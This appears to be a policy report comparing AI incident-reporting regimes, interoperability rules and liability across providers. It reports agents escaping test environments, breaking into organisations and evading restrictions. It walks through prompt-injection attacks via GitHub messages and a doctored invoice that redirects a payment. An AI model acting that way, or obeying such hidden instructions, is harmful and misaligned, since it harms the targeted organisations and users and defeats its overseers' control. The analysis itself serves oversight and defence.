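The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Industry has criticised these terms as vague. The Act does not say, for example, how much damage counts as serious.

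Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but sets no fixed deadline. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives companies that have signed it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly can report months after an event and still meet the deadline.

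The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed and how the company responded. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days after that. Signatories also have to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They have to report near misses only when a pattern of them seems connected to a serious incident.

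The code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. If an agent breaks into a company's network and does no lasting damage, its developer could argue that no serious incident has taken place.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider has to investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. National authorities have to pass every report to the European Commission immediately, which creates a shared file for the whole EU. They have seven days to take appropriate measures.

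Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the reporting duties in Articles 55 and 73 as separate, so one company may have to report the same event under both. This is unlikely for now because the high-risk rules have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it probably has little effect until they apply. Once they do, the AI Office will receive Article 73 reports about assistants whose provider also made the model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

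#### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

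SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law's definitions leave out many serious failures. For instance, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt or another reporting condition applied.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but gives developers less time than California, which allows 15 days from discovering an incident. Under the RAISE Act, they must report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so they can't wait for a full investigation.

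Both states require all frontier developers to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. The public can also report incidents, but officials are required to review only developers' reports.

California and New York give other developers little information about incidents. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's will follow a year later. If California reviews an incident just after publishing a summary, other developers could wait almost a year to read about it. By then, developers that were behind may have released open-weight models with the same capability. The states can share reports with other government bodies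 sooner, but neither law sets a deadline for warning other companies.

### Voluntary reporting

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 questions for governments and companies to answer about an event, including what harm it caused, who was affected and what the AI system was doing. Using the same questions makes it easier to recognise the same fault in reports from different countries. The framework doesn't oblige anyone to report. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news coverage, so it is likely to miss events that no journalist has heard of.

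The EU aims to align its approach with the OECD's framework and monitor, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, which the European Commission released with a draft form for Article 73. In November 2025 the Commission published a separate form for general-purpose models. New York and California specify only a few basic fields, such as the date, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

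Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats to their systems, and worrying new capabilities. These warnings can reach competitors much faster than a government's annual summary would.

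The agreement's main weakness is its limited membership. Six companies can build enough trust to exchange sensitive information, but when they signed, the group did not include xAI, DeepSeek, or the many companies that build assistants on other developers' models. Regulators also cannot fine members for withholding information.

### One event under every system

Suppose that in February 2027 a coding agent is updating software for a company in Spain. Without being told to, it breaks into a supplier's server and copies staff records. The agent's developer is a large American company that has signed the EU code and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. It also sells the agent in California and New York.

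The table compares this event with two variations. In one, the break-in also disrupts a hospital and a patient dies. In the other, nobody is hurt, but the agent runs on a small developer's model below every legal threshold.

| System | Nobody hurt | Hospital disrupted, patient dies | Small model, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and code | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious | Within 2 days if the disruption is serious and irreversible | No report |
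| EU Article 73 | No report; a coding agent is probably not high-risk | No report, for the same reason | No report |
| SB 53 | Probably no report | Within 15 days, if this counts as a loss of control | No report |
| RAISE Act | Probably no report | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | No report |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members can warn each other | Members can warn each other | The developer is not a member |

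The patient's death could lead to three mandatory reports, on different forms and with different deadlines. Unless the recipients compare reports, anyone who later combines their figures could count one death as three incidents. If the agent had been ranking job applicants instead of writing code, Article 73 could require a fourth report once the high-risk rules apply.

Under EU data protection law, the owner of the staff records may also have 72 hours to notify a privacy authority. But that report might not mention AI, since the owner may not know that an agent was responsible.

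The small developer doesn't have to report under any of the AI rules, even though its agent did exactly what the large developer's did. If the small developer was the first to have the problem, nobody else would get an early warning.

### What happened in 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested reporting in a concentrated market, where a few well-known companies dealt with regulators who were already watching them. Even so, outsiders uncovered some of the most important cases.

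OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible. Under the code's five-day rule, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report, 12 days after the attack ended.

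In another case, four cybersecurity researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which had also tried to get around their restrictions. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported the case before the researchers made it public.

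Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026) reported that the tests went back to April, so the announcement came at least three months after the earliest of them.

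In both companies' incidents, agents in a cybersecurity test reached the real internet. If Anthropic had noticed its problem in the spring and warned its competitors, OpenAI might have checked its test environment before July. That check might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped from their environment, whereas Anthropic's had been left connected by mistake. A shared file would be especially useful if several developers hired the same contractor to set up their tests, since the contractor could make the same mistake for each of them.

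The owner of a system that an AI agent enters will often be the first to notice a problem. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including those at Hugging Face and the wiki, and access to a Medicare portal (the Australian case). An owner who suspects an AI agent can ask a handful of frontier developers whether it was theirs. With hundreds of developers, and open-weight models that anyone can run, the owner might never find out whose agent it was.

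The AI Office's channels are also of limited use to such an owner. Help Net Security explains that the complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, which include reporting incidents. The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but it is for people with inside knowledge.

#### Unclear duties and incomplete reports

The uncertainty about break-ins has already affected these cases. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may have reported more than the law required.

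In another case, OpenAI did not formally report a security incident called "RubyGems". The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

OpenAI has promised to define when and how it will report such incidents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Other companies could adopt its definition, but if each wrote its own, their incident counts would not be comparable. A regulator should therefore publish examples of what companies must report, including break-ins that cause no lasting damage.

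A report may also leave out what the regulator most needs to know. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, says that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, and that the AI Office sent its formal questions after finding them insufficient. The office could ask because it already knew about the incidents, but it could not ask about an incident that a company had never disclosed.

### Who notices and who stays quiet

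A large provider can lose more from bad publicity, but it is also more likely to be caught if it hides an incident. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $50 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it costs $200 million. A company that cares only about money should report the incident when the chance of being caught is above 25%. Researchers and journalists watch ChatGPT closely, so that chance may be 60% for OpenAI, while it may be 5% for a little-known provider.

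Small providers may also fail to notice incidents. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a provider with a billion conversations a month will have about 100 cases in that time, while one with 2 million will have about one every five months. The small provider may also have nobody to investigate a strange complaint, and a reporting deadline that starts when an incident is discovered doesn't require it to look for one.

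Publishing the number of reports per provider could make this worse. Suppose two providers each have 20 incidents. If one checks all its records and reports 20, while the other checks a tenth and reports two, the second looks ten times safer. Regulators should publish how much each provider monitors alongside its number of reported incidents, and treat a very low number of reports as a reason to inspect.

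Employees and outside evaluators can report what a company would rather hide. SB 53 protects some employees who do so. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect model evaluation companies from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation. Evaluators that depend on a few large clients are especially vulnerable to retaliation.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

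On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

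The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting and analysing the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA also alerts the FAA, manufacturers and others who can fix it.

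Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver has other conditions and excludes crimes and accidents, so an airline cannot use it to escape responsibility for a crash.

The system works across competing airlines partly because individuals file the reports and don't need their employers' agreement. Airlines also fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's mistake is relevant to crews at other airlines.

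AI developers could use a similar system for near misses. A neutral body would receive these reports, and regulators would still receive those about serious harm. Employees and outside evaluators could report to the neutral body directly. Immunity like the FAA's should cover honest mistakes but not a developer's decision to skip a required test.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in such a concentrated market. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, and the mistake described in any one report could have happened at many airlines. A report of an agent that escaped during a large training run might fit only five companies. The neutral body could remove technical details or delay publication, but either would make the warning less useful. It could instead give the full details to security staff at every affected company and publish a shorter account. Anonymity would be easier in a market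 with hundreds of developers, but fewer of them would have staff who could detect a near miss.

### Numbering software vulnerabilities

In the 1990s, security products used different names for the same software flaw, so customers could not tell whether two products had found one problem or two. In 1999 MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw one number. The Heartbleed flaw, which exposed private data on many websites in 2014, is CVE-2014-0160.

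Competitors can use a common number for a flaw without revealing their product plans or agreeing on who was to blame. Hundreds of organisations, including Google and Microsoft, can assign numbers for flaws within their own area, so MITRE doesn't have to approve every entry itself. Customers use the numbers to check whether their software needs an update, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to take part.

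A similar number for AI faults would connect the three reports about the hospital in Spain. It would also help an analyst recognise when the same kind of hidden instruction works against assistants from several providers. If those assistants shared a model, the model's developer could list all the affected products.

AI faults are harder to catalogue than ordinary software flaws. A programmer can usually point to the faulty code and test whether an update has fixed it. An assistant may obey a harmful instruction only once in a thousand attempts, and a slightly different wording may get around the fix. Each entry would therefore need to include the model version, the test conditions and the failure rate, and the catalogue would need a rule for deciding when two behaviours count as the same fault.

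Publishing an entry too early could also help attackers. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they reveal it. A similar delay could give AI providers time to fix assistants they run themselves, but an open-weight developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

CVE also shows the danger of funding a shared service from one source. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the US government contract funding the list was about to expire, and officials extended it only at the last moment. Providers and several governments could share the cost of an AI list so that none of them could shut it down by withdrawing funding.

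## Making safety controls work across providers

A shared catalogue of AI faults would let one provider act on what another has found. It would be a form of interoperability, the ability of products from different providers to exchange data, commands or safety signals. Interoperability can mean that an assistant can operate another company's software, that users can move their data to a new assistant, or that a safety label or test result means the same thing at every provider. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, an assistant could control a user's calendar and bank account but give the user no way to move its memory to another assistant.

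### Connecting assistants to tools

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for exchanging messages that lets an assistant use outside tools such as a calendar or a company database. The tool's owner runs a program called a server. When an assistant connects, the server sends a plain-language list of what the tool can do. The assistant's model reads the list, chooses a function such as "create event", and sends the date and time. The server carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.

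Connecting 20 assistants to 500 tools would take 10,000 connectors, one for each pair. A common protocol would reduce that to 520, because each assistant and each tool would need only one.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The move makes it harder for Anthropic to change MCP in ways that favour Claude, so rivals take less risk in building on it. But the foundation can't make anyone use MCP safely. The specification requires developers to get the user's consent before an assistant calls a tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this.

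### Moving chats and memories

ChatGPT users can ask OpenAI for a file of their past conversations. Providers have no common format for such files, so a rival has to write software to read each one. Anthropic offers a simpler way to move memories to Claude. The user pastes a prompt into the old assistant to get a list of its memories, then pastes that list into Claude. The old provider does not have to cooperate, but the list may be incomplete or wrong because a model wrote it.

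When a user moves saved memories to a new assistant, a harmful instruction can move with them. If a malicious web page caused the old assistant to remember that the user always buys from a certain online pharmacy, the new assistant will inherit that false preference. The new assistant should therefore ask the user to check imported memories before acting on them.

EU data protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company. This right covers the messages a user typed to an assistant, but probably not what the assistant inferred from them, such as a guess that the user is pregnant. Those inferences may be a large part of what makes an assistant feel personal.

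### Labels and tests that mean the same everywhere

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for recording where an image came from. An image generator that uses the standard calculates a short code from the image, adds a statement that AI made it, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the image, the code no longer matches it.

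OpenAI began attaching these labels to ChatGPT's images in early 2024. A website can read them without any information about OpenAI's model, and would read another provider's labels the same way. But a screenshot removes the label. If providers label 90% of AI images and 30% of the labels disappear as people share them, only 63% of AI images still carry one, so a missing label is poor evidence that a picture is real.

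Providers also need common rules for reporting test results. Suppose two providers' models each complete a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. If one provider allows a single attempt and the other allows ten and counts any success, the first will report a 10% success rate and the second 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the models may be equally dangerous. A common format would have to record the number of attempts, the tools available, and whether safeguards were switched on. Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets different evaluators run a test with the same settings.

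### Access to Android under the Digital Markets Act

Companies can voluntarily agree on protocols and labels, but the owner of a phone operating system or messaging app may not want to let rival assistants in. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) that the act does not expressly list AI chatbots among the services it covers. So far the DMA has reached assistants through Google's older services, Android and Google Search.

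Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified 11 features that Google must open to rival AI services. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, users will be able to start a rival assistant with a spoken wake word, let it see what is on the screen, and have it carry out tasks inside other apps. Google had reserved many of these abilities almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices.

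Under a separate decision that day, AI chatbots that offer search can receive anonymised data from Google Search, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google may first assess whether giving the data to a particular company would create serious security or privacy risks.

None of the main deadlines had arrived by December 2026.

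| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Start sharing search data |
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying assistants that want the most sensitive features |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish final terms and accept applications, deciding each within four weeks |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the Android features |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time |

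Google has appealed against both decisions to the EU's General Court. Macfarlanes cites public reports that Google also wants the court to suspend the duty to share search data in the meantime. Google could not take back data it had already shared if it later won, so its request is stronger than one based only on lost business. The press had reported no ruling by early December.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

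The WhatsApp cases rest on an older rule, Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. An authority enforcing it has to prove dominance and abuse in each case, while the DMA sets duties in advance.

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke through WhatsApp, as the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. Meta had changed WhatsApp's terms on 15 October 2025 to exclude companies whose main offering was a general-purpose assistant. The change applied immediately to new assistants and three months later to existing ones, while Meta AI stayed available.

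Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. AGCM's *A576* (2025) records that the authority added the new terms to the case in November and ordered Meta to suspend them in December. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission provisionally considered the fee equivalent to a ban.

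On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends, or for up to three years. The Commission based the order on a preliminary view of the evidence, and its main investigation was still open in November. The Italian authority closed its own case in June because the Commission had taken over the case in Italy. Teleborsa's *AGCM chiude istruttoria su Meta AI* (2026) stresses that the closure did not clear Meta.

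Even this emergency order came nearly eight months after Meta changed its terms. A small assistant that reached most of its users through WhatsApp could have run out of money by then.

### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system, but only through strictly necessary and proportionate measures, which the gatekeeper has to justify. The Commission read this exception narrowly in an earlier decision about Apple. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) recounts that the Commission accepted integrity as a justification, but not security or privacy in general. Apple also could not reject companies on the ground that it did not trust them, because outsiders cannot verify trust.

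Google has more freedom under the Android decision. It may require certification before an assistant can use five of the 11 features, including operating other apps, changing system settings and searching data stored on the phone. An attacker who hijacked an assistant could do great damage with these features, but they are also among the most valuable to Gemini's rivals. Independent certifiers will take part, though Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves them and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of seriously harmful practices.

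Some critics thought the Commission's draft opened Android too far. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argued in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) that deep access for outside assistants conflicts with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to grant no more access than necessary. Certification partly answers this objection. Google still says the final decision will "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*.

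A safety reason can be sincere and still benefit the company that gives it. An authority will therefore learn more from how a restriction works than from trying to establish its motive. Meta gave a technical reason for its ban, with a spokesperson telling reporters that chatbots had strained systems not designed for them, according to GDN Online. The table compares Meta's ban and Google's certification using the same questions.

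| Question | Meta's WhatsApp ban | Google's Android certification |
|---|---|---|
| What harm would it prevent? | Overloaded systems | Attackers taking over a phone through an assistant |
| Does the company's own assistant face the same condition? | No, Meta AI stayed | Gemini should have to pass the same tests |
| Would a milder measure work? | A limit on messages, or a charge that covers the extra cost | User confirmation before payments, or limited access at first |
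| Can outsiders check the decision? | Meta applied the ban at its "sole discretion" (AGCM) | Partly, because independent certifiers take part |

Meta does badly on these questions, and MLex reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument about technical pressure. The answers for Google depend on terms it has not yet published. One condition, that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", could be read in many ways until someone defines a test for it.

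For example, certifiers could show each assistant 1,000 web pages containing hidden instructions. If a rival obeyed the instructions on 20 pages and Gemini obeyed those on 30, Google would have no safety reason to refuse only the rival. If the rival obeyed those on 200, Google could reasonably refuse it, even though doing so would help Gemini. The authority should also watch for tests that are too shallow. Google has four weeks to decide on an application, while Transluce has six weeks just to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

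### What common standards offer small providers

When one large provider serves a market, it can build a safeguard once and use it everywhere. Common standards could bring much of that advantage to a fragmented market. Suppose a tool for detecting hidden instructions costs €2 million to develop. If fifty providers each develop their own, they spend €100 million in total. If one develops it and the other 49 adapt it for €50,000 each, the total is about €4.5 million. Sharing would also weaken Sacks's objection that only large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of safety rules.

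A regulator would still have to check that all fifty providers had installed the tool and kept it switched on. A common test format would let it automate much of that work, which it could not do if every provider had built a different tool.

Data portability lets users leave an unsafe provider without losing years of history. Like other customer pressure, the threat of leaving works only against faults that users notice. Some people will also leave to avoid safeguards.

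Common standards can also give early entrants an advantage. The OECD urges governments to promote interoperability, but warns that open-source software and common standards can create network effects that favour a few companies.

### How connections spread harm

Connecting products creates dangers that neither product has alone. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated one with an MCP server that connects AI assistants to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker posts a message on someone's public project, with instructions to copy information from the owner's private projects into the public one. When the owner asks an assistant to review new messages, it follows those instructions. The attacker doesn't have to break into the account, because the assistant already has permission to read both projects and GitHub receives what look like ordinary requests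 from an authorised user.

Limiting an assistant to one project at a time would stop this attack but make the assistant less useful, because people connect assistants to several sources to combine what those sources contain.

Shared software can also spread its own flaws. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed that mcp-remote, a program for connecting assistants to remote MCP servers, could let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer. People had downloaded the program hundreds of thousands of times.

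Sharing a connector has mixed effects on overall risk. If fifty providers each write their own connector, and each connector has a 2% chance a year of a serious flaw, flaws affect an average of one provider a year. If all fifty share one connector with the same 2% chance, the average is still one, but any flaw affects all fifty at once. Extra scrutiny of the shared connector might cut the chance of a flaw to 0.5%, which would reduce the average to one provider every four years, but a flaw would still affect all fifty.

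One developer can write a fix for a shared flaw, but every provider has to install it. A provider that controls the whole market can update its own servers in an afternoon. In a fragmented market, some small providers may not hear about the flaw, and the foundation that maintains the protocol cannot disconnect them.

### One payment through three firms

Suppose a woman asks firm A's assistant to pay a plumber's bill of €4,000. The assistant calls a tool from firm B that reads invoices. Firm C made her phone and its operating system, which lets the assistant operate her banking app. A criminal has added hidden text to the invoice, instructing any AI that reads it to use a different account number. B's tool passes on the text, A's assistant follows it, and the money goes to the criminal.

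| Firm | How it could have stopped the payment | What it can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A, the assistant | Treat text from tools as information, never as instructions, and compare the account with earlier payments | The request, the tool's answer and the action chosen |
| B, the tool | Remove hidden text or mark it as suspicious | The invoice and its own answer, but not the payment |
| C, the phone | Show the user the recipient's real account details and ask for approval | Which app the assistant operated, but not why |

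The bank could also have compared the recipient's name with the account. Suppose that, without the bank's help, A's check catches 90% of such attacks, B's 50% and C's 80%, and that the checks fail independently. Then 1% of attacks succeed (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2). If A relies on C's approval screen and lets its own check weaken to 50%, the success rate rises to 5%. It rises further if C's screen repeats the assistant's summary, "Pay the plumber €4,000", because the user then approves the payment without seeing the changed account.

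After the theft, A has the fullest record, but it can't tell whether the hidden text came from the invoice or from B's tool. Under a common log format, all three companies could store the same random number with their part of the task's record, so that an investigator could put the parts together. The companies would need to limit how long they kept these logs, since they could reveal a lot about a person's finances.

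In the United Kingdom, A would find it hard to pass the blame to B. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes March 2026 guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority that firms are fully responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do and cannot shift that responsibility to a vendor. A could still try to recover its losses from B if they had a contract, but with an open protocol, the user may have connected B's tool herself and the two companies may never have dealt with each other.

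New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They do not cover purely financial losses, so the woman could not use them to recover her €4,000. She might get it back from her bank, which generally has to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but it is unsettled whether a payment by the customer's own assistant counts as unauthorised.

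If the assistant had deleted her family photographs instead, the product liability rules could apply. She could claim the whole loss from any company whose defective product caused it, and the companies would divide the cost between them. She would still have to work out whose product was defective, although a court can order a company to disclose evidence.

C could protect other customers by suspending A's assistant on all its phones. This would be much faster than asking a court or regulator to act, but C may sell a competing assistant. An independent body should therefore review the evidence within days, and C should have to suspend its own assistant if it has the same fault.

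If one company supplied the assistant, the tool and the phone, it would hold the complete record, have no other firm to blame, and be able to repair all three products together. But it might use the same model for all three checks, so one hidden sentence could fool all of them. No other company would have a log it could use to challenge the supplier's account.
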